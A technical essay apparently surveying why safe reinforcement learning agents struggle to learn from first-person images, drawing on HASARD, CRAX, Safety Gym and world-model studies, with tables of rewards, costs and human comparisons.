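Most of the later soccer systems gave their networks labels for the ball's position. HASARD's agents get no labels, so their networks can learn about ledges, lava and bystanders only from rewards and costs. Both signals carry little information about images, and costs become rarer as the agent becomes more careful.

### How reward trains an image encoder

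Tomilin and colleagues compress each image with a convolutional encoder whose design comes from a 2015 Atari agent. Its first layer has small filters, each 8 pixels square, that slide across the image and respond to certain patterns, such as an edge or a patch of colour. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. Two further layers of 512 units condense the result, and the GRU adds memory. The network then splits into an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic.

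The filters start out random. After each batch of experience, PPO adjusts every weight θ in the network, including those in the filters. Leaving out the limit on step size, the change is proportional to

A × ∇ log π(a | o),

where π(a | o) is the probability the network gave to the action it took, and ∇ gives the direction in which changing the weights raises that probability fastest. A is the advantage, which measures how much better things turned out than the critic expected.

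Suppose the agent in Remedy Rush happens to walk onto a medikit and receives a reward of 6. The advantage is positive, so the update makes walking forward more likely in that situation, partly by strengthening the filters that were active. Some of these filters responded to the medikit, and many responded to the wall behind it. The wall differs between medikits, so over many pickups the changes related to the wall largely cancel out, while those related to the medikit add up.

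The critic trains the same encoder. The critic can predict returns accurately only if the encoder gives different codes to images that lead to different returns. An object that never affects the return doesn't need to appear in the code.

In *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026) trained an agent on first-person images from Safety Gym, with reward but no cost. In the images they examined, the agent's critic attended only to the button or goal area that yielded reward. The policy also attended somewhat to other objects, which it needed in order to steer. Nothing in the training required the critic to represent harm, but the network's design also encourages such narrow attention, so other agents may be less selective.

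### Why a rare accident teaches so little

PointGoal's progress reward gives the encoder a training signal at every step. A step towards the goal earns up to 0.249 on open floor but receives −0.001 if a wall blocks it, so the encoder can learn to distinguish views with free floor ahead from views without it. Precipice Plunge similarly gives a reward of 0.05 for each unit of descent.

Some costs are just as frequent. In Volcanic Venture, the agent loses a health point at every tick it stands on lava, so a careless agent soon gathers many examples. But in Collateral Damage, the agent incurs a cost only when a bystander dies. At Level 1, PPO killed 41 bystanders per 525-decision episode, about one for every 13 decisions, while PPO-PID killed 5, or one for every 104. If an agent improved to one death in ten episodes, about four in five training batches of 1,024 decisions would contain no deaths.

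When an accident does happen, the encoder has to connect it with the right pixels in the right image. A rocket that flies for 30 ticks lands seven or eight decisions after the agent fired it. PPO can attribute the accident to that earlier decision, because with HASARD's settings an unexpected outcome seven decisions after an action counts about 65 per cent as much as an immediate one. But PPO also attributes the accident to the harmless decisions in between.

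Even in the right image, many patterns could explain the accident. Suppose the encoder responds to 1,000 patterns, each present in half of all images independently of the others. One accident leaves about 500 candidates, and about ten accidents leave one or two. Real patterns occur together, so more accidents are usually necessary. Safe steps help less than one might expect, because most images with a bystander are followed by no harm.

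PPO-Lagrangian applies the same update but combines the reward and cost advantages into A_R − λA_C. Raising λ gives each accident more weight, including its coincidental details, but the accident is still only one example.

A dense reward for progress might also never teach the encoder to tell lava from rock, because lava doesn't block the agent's way and the reward would be the same on both. The encoder would still learn to recognise walls well, because they do block the agent.

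### Reinforcement learning helps reasoning more than perception

Reward also has a limited effect on vision in models that can already see. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, studied four vision-language models on 17 benchmarks, starting with the questions each model got wrong. A stronger model described the image without being given the question, and the original model tried again using that description. The share of errors this corrected is the model's perceptual headroom. Then the original model described the image, and the stronger one answered from that description. The share of errors this corrected is the reasoning headroom.

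Benchmark names were a poor guide to what limits a model. On MathVista, which is meant to test mathematical reasoning, all four models had more to gain from better perception than from better reasoning.

Reinforcement learning produced smaller gains on benchmarks with more perceptual headroom. The table shows this for two benchmarks and two sizes of the Qwen3-VL model. GRPO, a standard method, compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones.

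| Model | Training | MATH-Vision | PerceptionBench | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | None | 13.5 | 22.7 | 44.0 |
| 2 billion parameters | GRPO | 18.1 | 21.3 | 46.5 |
| 2 billion parameters | GRPO with attention training | 21.1 | 24.4 | 49.4 |
| 4 billion parameters | None | 30.3 | 24.8 | 54.6 |
| 4 billion parameters | GRPO | 37.1 | 25.7 | 57.0 |
| 4 billion parameters | GRPO with attention training | 40.5 | 27.9 | 59.5 |

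Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the reward affects the model. The reward changes the probabilities of the words in an answer, and affects where the model looks only through those probabilities. It is also ambiguous, because a model can look at the right part of the image but reason badly and fail, and the update then discourages both the looking and the reasoning.

Their remedy, the attention training in the table, takes the best of eight attempts at a question and trains the model to attend to the same parts of the image in its weaker attempts. This improved results on both benchmarks without labels for the relevant part of the image.

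The relationship with headroom is a trend across benchmarks, and the training runs used a single random seed. These models also answer questions about still images and start with a capable visual system. An agent in HASARD starts with random filters, so it has to learn far more of its vision from reward. However, it needs to recognise only a few kinds of object and has hundreds of millions of steps to learn them.

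### Training signals that don't depend on accidents

Image augmentation lets an agent learn more from each experience. It shifts, rotates or recolours an observation and trains the network to give the same value or action as for the original image. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the alteration must preserve whatever matters for the task.

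That condition is hard to meet in first-person safety tasks. Shifting a HASARD image four columns sideways changes a target's apparent direction by about 3.6 degrees, or 31 units at a distance of 500. An agent that learned to ignore such shifts would aim badly. The feet of a creature 744 units away are only 2.6 rows from the horizon in the image, so a vertical shift of four rows would destroy that distance cue. Mirroring the image is safe only if training also swaps the left and right actions.

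Auxiliary tasks give the encoder something else to predict. Each task has its own small output network, and its errors flow back into the shared encoder along with those from the reward:

L = L_RL + Σ wᵢLᵢ,

where L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss, Lᵢ the error on auxiliary task i and wᵢ its weight. If the task is to predict a depth map at HASARD's resolution, every image supplies 9,216 target values whether or not anyone gets hurt. The simulator provides these values during training, and the agent doesn't need them afterwards.

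The choice of auxiliary task affects what the encoder learns. Predicting the next observation encourages it to represent how things move. Predicting the agent's action between two images encourages it to represent what the agent controls, which may leave out a creature that moves by itself. A depth task favours large surfaces, since a distant barrel covers only about 10 of the image's 9,216 pixels. As Echchahed and Castro note, an auxiliary task is not guaranteed to help with the main one, and the loss weights need tuning.

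A pretrained encoder provides visual features learned from other images, so the agent can use its own experience to learn what to do. In Jin and Shimada's quadrotor experiment, pretraining at least doubled the success rate over learning from reward alone, even though all the agents had depth images. A frozen vision-language model could also score each view for danger, providing a warning before any accident. But an encoder trained on photographs may not distinguish healing items from harmful ones in a 1993 game, and if it is frozen, the agent's training can't correct this.

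Training can also give privileged information to the critic, as Tirumala and colleagues did for their soccer robots. *PIGDreamer* (2025), a method for safe reinforcement learning under partial observability, instead gives the information to a learned model of the environment, with separate encoders for the observation and the privileged data.

The agent still cannot detect hazards hidden from its view. If a pillar hides a bystander in one shot out of ten, a well-informed critic will penalise exactly that shot. The policy receives the same view of the pillar in all ten, so it can learn only the average risk of firing there.

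### World models and the small-object problem

A world model is a network that takes the current situation and an action and predicts the next situation, the reward and whether the episode ends. The agent can then practise in episodes that the model generates, where accidents harm nobody. World models also usually learn from stored experience, so they can train on one recorded accident many times, whereas PPO discards each batch after using it.

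In many of these models, an encoder compresses each image into a short code, the latent state, and a decoder redraws the image from that code. Training minimises the average squared difference between the original and redrawn pixels. This average weights every pixel equally, so a hazard that covers only a few pixels has very little effect on it.

A hazard of 4 by 8 pixels covers 32 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 by 64 image, or 0.8 per cent. Suppose it differs from the floor by half the full range of brightness. If the model omits the hazard and paints floor in its place, the loss rises by

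0.0078 × 0.5² ≈ 0.002.

An error of 4.4 per cent of the brightness range in every pixel would raise the loss as much as leaving out the hazard. A model with limited capacity may therefore reduce the loss more by reproducing the shade of the walls accurately than by keeping the hazard.

Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) report in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that, in the game Hollow Knight, a world model called STORM reproduced the scenery accurately but missed both the player's character and the boss it was fighting. They added a frozen segmentation network that tracks important objects after a person has marked them in a few frames. This network works on the full-size image and gives the world model a separate code for each object.

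On 26 Atari games, this raised the mean score from 114.2 to 134.8 per cent, where random play scores 0 and a human player 100. In the 13 games where the segmentation network could reliably find every important object, the mean rose from 147.7 to 186.2. In the other 13 it rose only from 80.8 to 83.4, which suggests that finding the objects helped. The method still requires someone to know in advance which objects matter, so an unexpected hazard gets no code of its own.

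Other methods change the input or the loss. *TaskSense* (2026) filters the image before it reaches the encoder, to keep irrelevant scenery out of the latent state. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) weights each pixel by how much the controller's action changes when the area around that pixel is hidden. This favours whatever the controller already responds to, so the world model will tend to miss any hazard that the controller misses. In small-scale experiments, Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, stopped redrawing the image and instead trained latent states to be informative about local patches of future images. A hazard that fills 0.8 per cent of an image can fill half of an 8 by 8 patch, so the model should be less likely to miss it.

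A model can also generate good images but miss the events that matter most for predicting return. Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, paired imagined Atari sequences of 60 steps with real ones that had the same start and actions. They replaced selected imagined frames with the real ones and measured how much this reduced the error in predicted return. Replacing the frames around rewards and episode endings removed a median of 70 per cent of the error, although those frames looked no worse than the rest. Replacing an equal number of random frames removed 17 per cent, and replacing the frames with the largest pixel errors removed 15 per cent.

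A network trained to minimise squared error tends to predict an average of the possible futures, in which a brief event can fade away. Liu and Tang compared such a network with a diffusion model, which generates one possible future at a time. With the diffusion model, the share of real reward events that appeared at the right step in the imagined frames rose from 6 to 36 per cent in Seaquest and from 9 to 94 per cent in Freeway. The study didn't cover costs, but a collision is also a brief event, so a model that looks convincing could leave out collisions.

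To address the shortage of collisions, *SafeDojo* (2026) trained a world model for a robot arm, and a separate network that predicts contact with obstacles, on 750 simulated trajectories with collisions and 750 without for each group of tasks. It then trained the robot's policy in the world model under a Lagrangian constraint. On the obstacle layouts used for training, the policy completed tasks without a collision 8.25 percentage points more often than the best competing method. With obstacles in new positions, it was only about as good as the best method without a world model. A predictor trained on equal numbers may also overestimate how common collisions are, although that is a smaller problem than having no collisions in the training data.

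### Object codes, latent states and raw pixels

Nishimoto and Matsubara's agent, STICA, learns to separate objects without labeled frames. It splits each 64 by 64 first-person image into five codes, ideally one per object, and keeps the static background separate. A transformer, a network that relates every item in a set to every other, predicts how the codes will change. The table shows average reward per episode on three of the eight Safety Gym tasks and across all eight. TWM and DreamerV3 are world-model agents that use one code for the whole scene.

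| Agent | PointGoal1 | PointButton1 | CarButton1 | Mean of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.00 | 4.94 | 0.95 | 3.15 |
| TWM | 9.89 | 2.79 | 3.79 | 8.39 |
| DreamerV3 | 19.13 | 4.01 | 5.20 | 10.20 |
| STICA | 13.63 | 11.52 | 9.65 | 12.38 |

STICA did best where the agent had to pick out one button among several while obstacles moved around it. DreamerV3 did better on PointGoal1, which has fewer objects. Nishimoto and Matsubara removed parts of STICA on two tasks and found that encoding objects separately added little by itself. Most of the benefit came from the networks that used these encodings, particularly a mechanism that directs attention to relevant objects.

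STICA was evaluated only on reward, although Safety Gym also reports cost. The results therefore don't show whether it collided less than the other agents or reached more buttons by pushing through the obstacles.

*Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lim, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compares Atari agents whose policies work from images with agents whose policies work from latent states. A policy that receives 64 by 64 colour images gets 12,288 numbers at each step and has to learn both what they mean and what to do. A policy that receives a latent state only has to learn what to do.

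DIAMOND, an agent whose policy works from images, had the best overall average of the agents compared. But its average on the 13 games where agents do well relative to humans was 21 times its average on the other 13, where it came last. It struggled most in games with many possible actions or with shooting. In *BankHeist*, it repeatedly blew itself up with its own dynamite.

Lim and colleagues moved DIAMOND's world model into a latent space and changed little else. The new agent, JEDI, did better than DIAMOND on the 13 hard games and learned not to use the dynamite. These results support their explanation that DIAMOND had too much to learn at once.

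Images can have an advantage when small details matter. In *Breakout*, where the player has to follow a tiny ball, DIAMOND scored 4.54 times the human level, while the best earlier latent agent scored only 1.02 times. However, the latent agent JEDI scored 5.35 times the human level, so a latent state doesn't have to lose small objects.

### When caution cuts off experience

All these methods learn from images, and the agent's own behaviour determines which images it gets. If it incurs heavy costs early in training, it may learn to stay away from hazards before it has learned to recognise them. It then sees hazards up close less often and gets less feedback about which objects are harmful, so its vision stops improving and staying away remains its best option. This is an inference, since none of the experiments below measured perception and caution separately.

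*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes how heavy penalties for early violations can trap agents in poor strategies and deter exploration. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem when rewards are sparse, because the network that estimates safety becomes too conservative.

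Remedy Rush shows how this could happen. Level 1 starts with 30 health vials worth 1 each and 40 harmful items, while Level 3 starts with 10 vials and 80 harmful items. Counting only these items, an agent that can't tell them apart and picks up everything breaks even when the penalty λ for each harmful item is 0.75 at Level 1 or 0.125 at Level 3. If the penalty is any higher, the agent does better by picking up nothing, but then it can't learn which items are good.

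Raising a fixed penalty can abruptly lower both cost and reward. In HASARD, when Tomilin and colleagues doubled the penalty per harmful item from 1 to 2 at Level 1 of Remedy Rush, the average cost fell from 6.03 to 0.03 and the reward from 18.3 to zero.

The experiments also included hard constraints, with a cost budget of zero and severe consequences for any violation. In Volcanic Venture, for example, touching lava ends the episode. The table gives average rewards at Level 1.

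| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, ordinary budget | PPO-Lagrangian, zero budget | PPO, same hard consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 7.51 | 0.01 | 13.97 |
| Volcanic Venture | 42.40 | 1.15 | 15.47 |
| Remedy Rush | 36.37 | 0.01 | 18.09 |
| Collateral Damage | 29.09 | 0.15 | 10.12 |
| Precipice Plunge | 147.24 | 194.4 | 38.40 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 21.49 | 0.03 | 3.73 |

In five of the six tasks, PPO-Lagrangian became almost completely passive. The hard consequences can't fully explain this, because PPO faced them too and still earned some reward. In Precipice Plunge, PPO-Lagrangian did better than with the ordinary budget. Reward in that task increases with every unit of descent, and the Level 1 staircase has steps of 24 units, far below the 96 at which falls begin to cause damage. The agent could therefore earn reward from the start without risk, which gave it an incentive to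 keep moving.

The update rule for λ, the penalty for harm, helps to explain why the other agents didn't recover. With a budget d of zero, the change η(C − d) can never be negative, so λ can't fall. With a budget above zero, λ can fall when C is below d, and the agent can then venture out again. Maps of where PPO-PID went at Level 1 of Remedy Rush show such a recovery. The agent first wandered at random, then collected items recklessly, then restricted its movements to reduce cost, and finally learned to collect many items safely.

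Starting with easier levels should help if early caution is the problem. Tomilin and colleagues trained two PPO-PID agents for 300 million steps each, one entirely at Level 3 and the other for 100 million steps at each level in turn, then tested both at Level 3.

| Training | Remedy Rush reward | Remedy Rush cost | Collateral Damage reward | Collateral Damage cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 only | 6.65 | 3.89 | 11.46 | 5.29 |
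| Levels 1, 2 and 3 | 18.82 | 4.90 | 15.32 | 5.22 |

In Remedy Rush, the gradual approach nearly tripled the reward. It also outperformed 500 million steps of training at Level 3 alone, which earned a reward of 13.51 in the main experiments. The agent trained only at Level 3 also incurred less cost, which would fit with it being too cautious. Level 1 is well suited to learning what the items look like, because it has more vials, fewer harmful items and none of the periodic darkness of the higher levels. In Collateral Damage, the reward rose by a third at almost the same cost, so excessive caution is a less obvious explanation there.

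Agents that started at Level 1 may have learned to recognise objects better, or to move and aim better. Researchers could test which by giving a new agent at Level 3 only the encoder trained at Level 1. If the new agent did nearly as well as one trained on all three levels, most of the benefit would have come from learning to recognise objects.

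## Measuring how much of the difficulty is visual

To find out how much of a task's difficulty is visual, researchers can give the agent information it would otherwise have to work out from the image, such as true distances, and measure how much its score improves. They can also compare its scores on different tasks with a human player's. The first method is cleaner because the task stays the same, but neither produces a simple percentage.

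The gain from better vision depends on how good the agent already is at everything else. Suppose an agent recognises a hazard in half of its encounters and responds well half the time when it does, so that it handles 25 per cent of encounters safely. Perfect recognition alone would raise this to 50 per cent, as would perfect responses alone, while both together would raise it to 100. Each improvement alone closes a third of the gap, and the last third closes only when the agent has both. An agent with poor vision may gain nothing from perfect vision if it responds badly to whatever it sees.

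### Adding depth and object labels in HASARD

HASARD tested the effect of depth information in Precipice Plunge, the cave descent, at Level 2. It added ViZDoom's depth map, with values from 0 (nearest) to 255 (farthest), to the three colour channels and trained PPO on the combined input. Reward rose by 34 per cent.

PPO ignores damage, which limits what this result shows about safety. In the main experiments, PPO earned a reward of 325 at this level while taking damage of 608, about twelve times the budget of 50. It can use depth to find a way down, but has no incentive to choose one that avoids damage. The gain is good evidence that PPO had trouble judging depth from colour alone, but it doesn't show that depth made the agent safer. An agent with a clearer view of the cave might even fall farther.

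The segmentation test used PPO-PID, which keeps to a budget, in Level 2 of Armament Burden. The developers gave each of 14 labels (seven types of weapon, four types of obstacle, walls, surfaces and the agent itself) a fixed colour and trained PPO-PID on the recoloured images instead of the originals. Reward rose by 21 per cent at a similar cost.

Recolouring identifies each object for the agent and removes textures and shading that the encoder would otherwise have to learn to ignore. Part of the 21 per cent may therefore come from making learning easier, rather than from adding information the agent couldn't have obtained from the original image. This difficulty is still visual, but longer training might reduce it.

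The developers chose each task because they expected the extra information to matter there. Armament Burden has many objects and varied textures, and Precipice Plunge depends on judging drops. The two results can't represent the other four tasks, and averaging them would probably overstate how much the same help would improve results across the benchmark.

### The same test in driving, deathmatches and robot manipulation

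Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019) tried this approach before HASARD. In *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, they gave agents depth, segmentation and optical flow alongside the ordinary image. In two tasks, set in Grand Theft Auto V, the agent drove a car through a city or rode a dirt bike along a trail. In the third, it fought enemies in a Doom labyrinth. With all the extra images, the success rate in driving and riding roughly doubled, and the number of kills in Doom rose by more than 20 per cent. Depth and segmentation helped most, while optical flow helped little.

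The doubling mostly reflects performance in unfamiliar places. The driving agents learned by imitating the equivalent of 3.5 hours of driving by the game's autopilot, and Zhou and colleagues tested them in parts of the map they had never visited. A trip succeeded only if the agent arrived with the vehicle undamaged. On tracks included in the training data, an agent with only the ordinary image succeeded on at least 97 per cent of trips, about as many as one with the true extra images. It could evidently extract what it needed from the image on roads it knew, but its method often failed elsewhere. HASARD scores agents on the level they trained on, so its agents are less likely to benefit from extra images in this way.

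Zhou and colleagues also replaced the true extra images with ones that a small network predicted from the latest two camera frames. Performance still improved significantly on all three tasks. The predictions contained only information already in the frames, so part of the agents' difficulty was learning to extract it. Estimated depth reduced collisions in RVN-Bench for the same reason.

Two details of the set-up affect how far these results apply to safety. In Doom, the ordinary image was greyscale, so the labels may have helped partly by restoring distinctions that colour would have provided. In the driving tasks, the agent controlled only the steering, while a separate controller held the car at about 25 miles per hour. An agent that can't brake has little use for the speed of a car crossing in front of it, so the small benefit from optical flow is weak evidence about how much motion matters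 to an agent that can slow down or wait.

A later Doom experiment suggests that it matters how the agent receives the labels. In the master's thesis *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation*, Huang (2025) trained PPO agents on a single map for deathmatches, in which players try to kill one another. On the training map, a retextured version of it and two unfamiliar maps, agents that received labels as a fourth channel alongside the colour image did significantly better than agents with colour alone. Agents that received only the labels did about as well as those with only the colour image. Labels evidently preserve most of what matters in a deathmatch, but the colour image contains useful information that they omit.

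An earlier study of Doom deathmatches had found only a marginal benefit from predicted labels. Huang suggests this was partly because the study turned labels into colours before shrinking the image. If red means enemy and blue means wall, shrinking can blend the two along an enemy's outline into purple, which might be the colour for a medikit. HASARD also turned labels into colours, and it normally shrinks images before the network receives them. If blending occurred there too, the 21 per cent gain understates what clean labels would have achieved, especially for small and distant weapons.

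Depth doesn't always produce large gains. *UNITAS* (October 2026) supplied true depth to a model that controls a robot arm, and success over 10,030 simulated episodes rose from 81.35 to 84.68 per cent. The gains were largest when the researchers moved the camera (about 18 points) or added noise to its images (about 10 points), but success fell by 7 points under one of the other kinds of disturbance. After training with depth, the model reached 84.43 per cent when it instead inferred the spatial information from colour images. The result fits the pattern in the driving tasks, where supplied information helped most when the view differed from what the agent was used to, although controlling an arm at a table is a very different problem from descending through a cave.

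### Replacing the camera with sensor readings

A more drastic version of the test removes the camera. *CRAX*, a benchmark by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (June 2026), trained the same algorithms with three kinds of observation. State-based agents received a list of numbers, called a vector, that describes their own body and, in the navigation tasks, includes range readings and compass directions. First-person agents received a 64-by-64-pixel colour image from a camera on their body. The remaining agents received an image of the same size from a camera outside the body, usually above it.

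Agents learned something useful from images in only three of CRAX's eight tasks. In all three, a small sphere navigates an arena. In Point Goal, it visits a series of targets among hazards. In Point Push, it pushes a block to a target. In Point Circle, it circles a fixed point and incurs a cost for crossing a boundary. The researchers compared plain PPO with PPO-Lagrangian and two other constrained methods, all at Level 1. Every method earned less reward from first-person images than from the vector, and still less from the outside view. With images, the constrained methods also had more trouble staying within the cost budget.

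This is the most direct evidence that safe behaviour is harder to learn from pixels, but the comparison changes the information available to the agent as well as its format. The sphere's vector has 62 numbers, which include its velocity. The image has 12,288, and the agent receives only one frame at a time, with no memory of earlier ones. It therefore can't measure its own speed, which it must know to stop before a hazard. Range sensors can also cover directions outside a camera's field of view. A fairer test of perception would give the image agent its own velocity and a recurrent memory, or remove velocity from the vector.

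The training method may have put the image agents at a further disadvantage, because its augmentation randomly shifted their images by up to four pixels, a sixteenth of the width.

The outside view should reduce two of the problems with a first-person camera, because it can show what is behind the agent and a hazard seen from above is less likely to be hidden behind another. Agents still did poorly with it, which suggests that those problems were not the main obstacles. In Point Push, no method learned to push the block from this view. The view may be harder to use because the agent first has to find itself in the picture, and objects may cover fewer pixels. An overhead view can work in a simpler setting, since Iceland and colleagues' agent crossed its field of sprinklers in most attempts using overhead images centred on itself.

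The three navigation tasks also leave out much of what makes HASARD visually demanding. At Level 1, the hazards in Point Goal don't move, the target in Point Push doesn't move either, and Point Circle has no hazards apart from its boundary. The loss of reward from using images therefore can't come from failing to predict how a hazard will move.

On the other five tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy from images, and that includes PPO, which didn't have to worry about cost. Four of them are about controlling a body with legs:

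| Task | What the agent has to do | What incurs cost |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Velocity | run forward | exceeding a speed limit |
| Humanoid Height | move forward under a low ceiling | rising above a set height |
| Spider Lift | walk on six legs | putting certain feet on the ground |
| Walker Pathway | walk along a path on two legs | stepping into hazard zones, or falling |
| Reacher Reach | move a two-part arm to a target | touching hazards with the arm |

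In the first three, the cost depends entirely on the agent's own body, so there is no external hazard to see. The humanoid has to coordinate 17 motors to stay upright, usually using a vector of 376 numbers that includes the positions and speeds of its joints. The agents trained on images had no sense of joint position or balance and received only one small picture at a time. A camera on the body may not show the legs at all, and a single frame can't show how fast the humanoid is falling or whether it is over the speed limit.

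Their failure is evidence that a single image is a poor substitute for body sensors. It is much weaker evidence about whether agents can recognise hazards, which only Walker Pathway and Reacher Reach require. Even in those two tasks, an agent that can't control its legs or arm never gets far enough to show whether it can recognise the hazards.

### Tasks that stay hard without a camera

If an agent with accurate sensor readings also fails at a task, vision can't fully explain the difficulty. The main experiments in CRAX, for example, didn't use images. The table gives rewards in Point Goal, with costs in brackets. All the agents received the same kind of vector, and the cost budget was 25. P3O increases a penalty on cost when the agent violates the constraint and relaxes it otherwise, while FOCOPS limits how far each update can change the policy.

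| Algorithm | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.6 (100.4) | 30.0 (97.3) | 25.7 (192.7) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 (24.9) | 16.7 (7.3) | 7.0 (18.8) |
| PPO-PID | 34.0 (24.9) | 25.6 (25.3) | 8.6 (26.0) |
| P3O | 33.6 (25.2) | 64.1 (23.4) | 56.0 (23.5) |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 (25.1) | 73.3 (24.6) | 63.6 (26.6) |

PPO-PID's reward fell by 75 per cent between Level 1 and Level 3 of Point Goal, where agents don't rely on a camera, and by 77 per cent in HASARD's Precipice Plunge, where they do. A steep decline at higher levels therefore doesn't show, by itself, that an agent can't see well enough. At Level 3 of Point Goal, P3O earned more than six times as much reward as PPO-PID at a slightly lower cost, so the sensors provided enough information for a much better policy than the one PPO-PID learned.

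The settings of a learning algorithm can matter just as much. In Point Push, Tomilin and colleagues reduced the limit on how far PPO-Lagrangian could change an action's probability in one update, from 0.3 to 0.1. Its reward rose from 25 to 81 with no improvement to the agent's sensors, while its cost stayed at about 25. In percentage terms, that increase is far larger than the gain from depth or segmentation in HASARD, although percentages from such different tasks are only loosely comparable.

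Agents also fail on Safety-Gymnasium's *FormulaOne* racetrack even when they don't have to interpret images. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained agents on numerical observations instead of images. The track has seven stages, and at the level they analysed in detail, none of the trained policies completed even one. Policies with a lower safety cost had mostly just driven less far. Most of these agents trained for only a million steps, compared with 500 million in HASARD's main experiments, so longer training might have helped. But if an image-based agent failed on this track after a million steps, its vision would not necessarily be the cause.

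Tetteh and Fleming also tried to add the visual warning that the numerical agents lacked. They used a frozen vision-language model, CLIP, to compare each rendered frame with descriptions of danger, such as a car about to crash into a barrier, and fed the scores into training. The scores didn't rise in the 40 steps before a collision. Visual information helps only if it contains the warning the agent needs, and a general model's scores may not provide it.

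Agents don't obviously give up more reward for safety when they use a camera, either. In Safety Gym, where agents had lidar-style readings, PPO-Lagrangian earned about 24 per cent of PPO's return. In HASARD, it earned on average 67 per cent of PPO's reward at Level 1 and 42 per cent at Level 3. Different tasks and budgets could account for the difference, and the scores use different scales. Still, if first-person vision were the main reason that safe behaviour reduces reward so much, one would expect the lower percentages in HASARD.

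### PPO-PID against a human player

A human player is another reference point, because people see depth and motion well. HASARD reports one person's average reward and cost over ten episodes of each task and level. The table shows PPO-PID's reward followed by the human's, with the agent's reward as a percentage of the human's in brackets.

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 9.0 / 18.6 (48%) | 5.5 / 16.9 (33%) | 2.8 / 9.0 (31%) |
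| Volcanic Venture | 45.2 / 57.1 (79%) | 33.5 / 42.9 (78%) | 25.8 / 35.3 (73%) |
| Remedy Rush | 38.2 / 51.0 (75%) | 32.9 / 34.7 (95%) | 13.5 / 36.9 (37%) |
| Collateral Damage | 43.3 / 42.3 (102%) | 27.2 / 17.3 (157%) | 14.5 / 16.4 (88%) |
| Precipice Plunge | 231.5 / 243.1 (95%) | 162.2 / 226.1 (72%) | 54.0 / 104.6 (52%) |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 26.5 / 31.5 (84%) | 20.8 / 34.7 (60%) | 20.5 / 37.1 (55%) |

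The budget was 50 in Armament Burden, Volcanic Venture and Precipice Plunge, and 5 in the other three tasks. Neither player exceeded it by more than 13 per cent on average, so these scores for behaviour that counts as safe are roughly comparable.

The developers report that PPO-PID performs comparably to the human only in Collateral Damage, the task that depends most on prediction. This suggests that prediction is not the main obstacle for these agents. Some of the agent's advantage at Level 2 comes from taking more risk, since it killed 5.1 bystanders per episode compared with the human's 3.1. At Level 3, where both killed about 5, the human earned slightly more reward.

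An agent can match a person in this task without seeing motion as well as a person does. The human had to react in real time to a game running at 35 ticks a second, while the agent could choose a precise action at every decision. The agent may also have learned to fire a fixed distance ahead of targets, which takes little prediction.

At every level, PPO-PID did worst relative to the human in Armament Burden, which demands relatively little judgement of distance or motion. The safety constraint can't explain the gap, because PPO had no such constraint and still earned only 9.7 at Level 1, about half the human's reward. Poor object recognition seems to explain only a small part of it. If the 21 per cent gain from segmentation applied to PPO-PID's score at Level 2, the reward would rise from 5.5 to about 6.7, closing about a tenth of the gap to the human's 16.9.

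Precipice Plunge looks much more like a problem of perception. At Level 1, where each step is too low to cause damage on its own, PPO-PID nearly matched the human, but it fell further behind at each higher level. The human took about 0.2 units of damage per unit of reward at all three levels, while the agent took 0.19 at Level 1, 0.31 at Level 2 and 0.92 at Level 3. At Level 3 the agent used its whole damage budget, earning half as much reward as the human and taking more than twice the damage. Excessive caution doesn't explain this result, because it would have kept damage low as well as reward.

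Unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 487 at Level 3, at a cost of 894, so the agent could find a way down. The difficulty was in descending without getting hurt, which is where judging drops should matter most. This is still indirect evidence that the difficulty is visual, since an agent might recognise a safe ledge but miss it through poor control, or fail to learn that a longer route avoids damage.

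### Strategies that the agents never found

HASARD attributes many of the human's higher scores at the harder levels to strategy. In Armament Burden, a player who has picked up a very heavy weapon far from the starting zone can discard everything and collect lighter weapons instead. None of the algorithms learned to do this. They avoided heavy weapons altogether, which kept their load down but gave up any reward from them.

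Discarding weapons brings no immediate reward and helps only when the agent later delivers something. With HASARD's settings, a delivery five seconds after discarding gives that action about 7 per cent of the direct credit an immediate reward would, and a delivery ten seconds after gives about half a per cent. The critic can make up for this delay once it has learned that a lighter load leads to higher rewards. But it can learn this only from episodes in which the agent discards its weapons and then uses the freed capacity well, and an untrained agent rarely does both by chance.

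Level 3 adds decoys, which weigh the agent down but earn nothing on delivery, and no algorithm learned to leave them behind. This failure could be partly visual if decoys look like weapons. It could also come from delayed feedback, because an agent that delivers four objects at once doesn't find out directly which of them was worthless. Decoys can't account for much of the gap between the agent and the human, since the agent earned 33 per cent of the human's reward at Level 2, which has no decoys, and 31 per cent at Level 3.

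In Remedy Rush, poor strategy can leave an agent unable to see well. At Levels 2 and 3, the scene goes dark at intervals, and the agent can't easily tell healing items from harmful ones. Night-vision goggles somewhere on the map solve this problem for the rest of the episode, but no algorithm learned to look for them early and consistently. An agent that picks up a harmful item in the dark has failed to recognize it, but a better encoder might not have helped. The agent needed to learn that a detour to find the goggles at the start would help it later.

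The scores only partly fit this explanation. At Level 2, which already has darkness and goggles, PPO-PID earned 95 per cent of the human's reward, although its cost was 5.2 compared with the human's 1.2. At Level 3, where healing items are scarcer and harmful ones more common, its reward fell far below the human's. Training on the easier levels first nearly tripled its Level 3 reward without changing what its camera showed there, so at least part of the problem was in how the agent learned.

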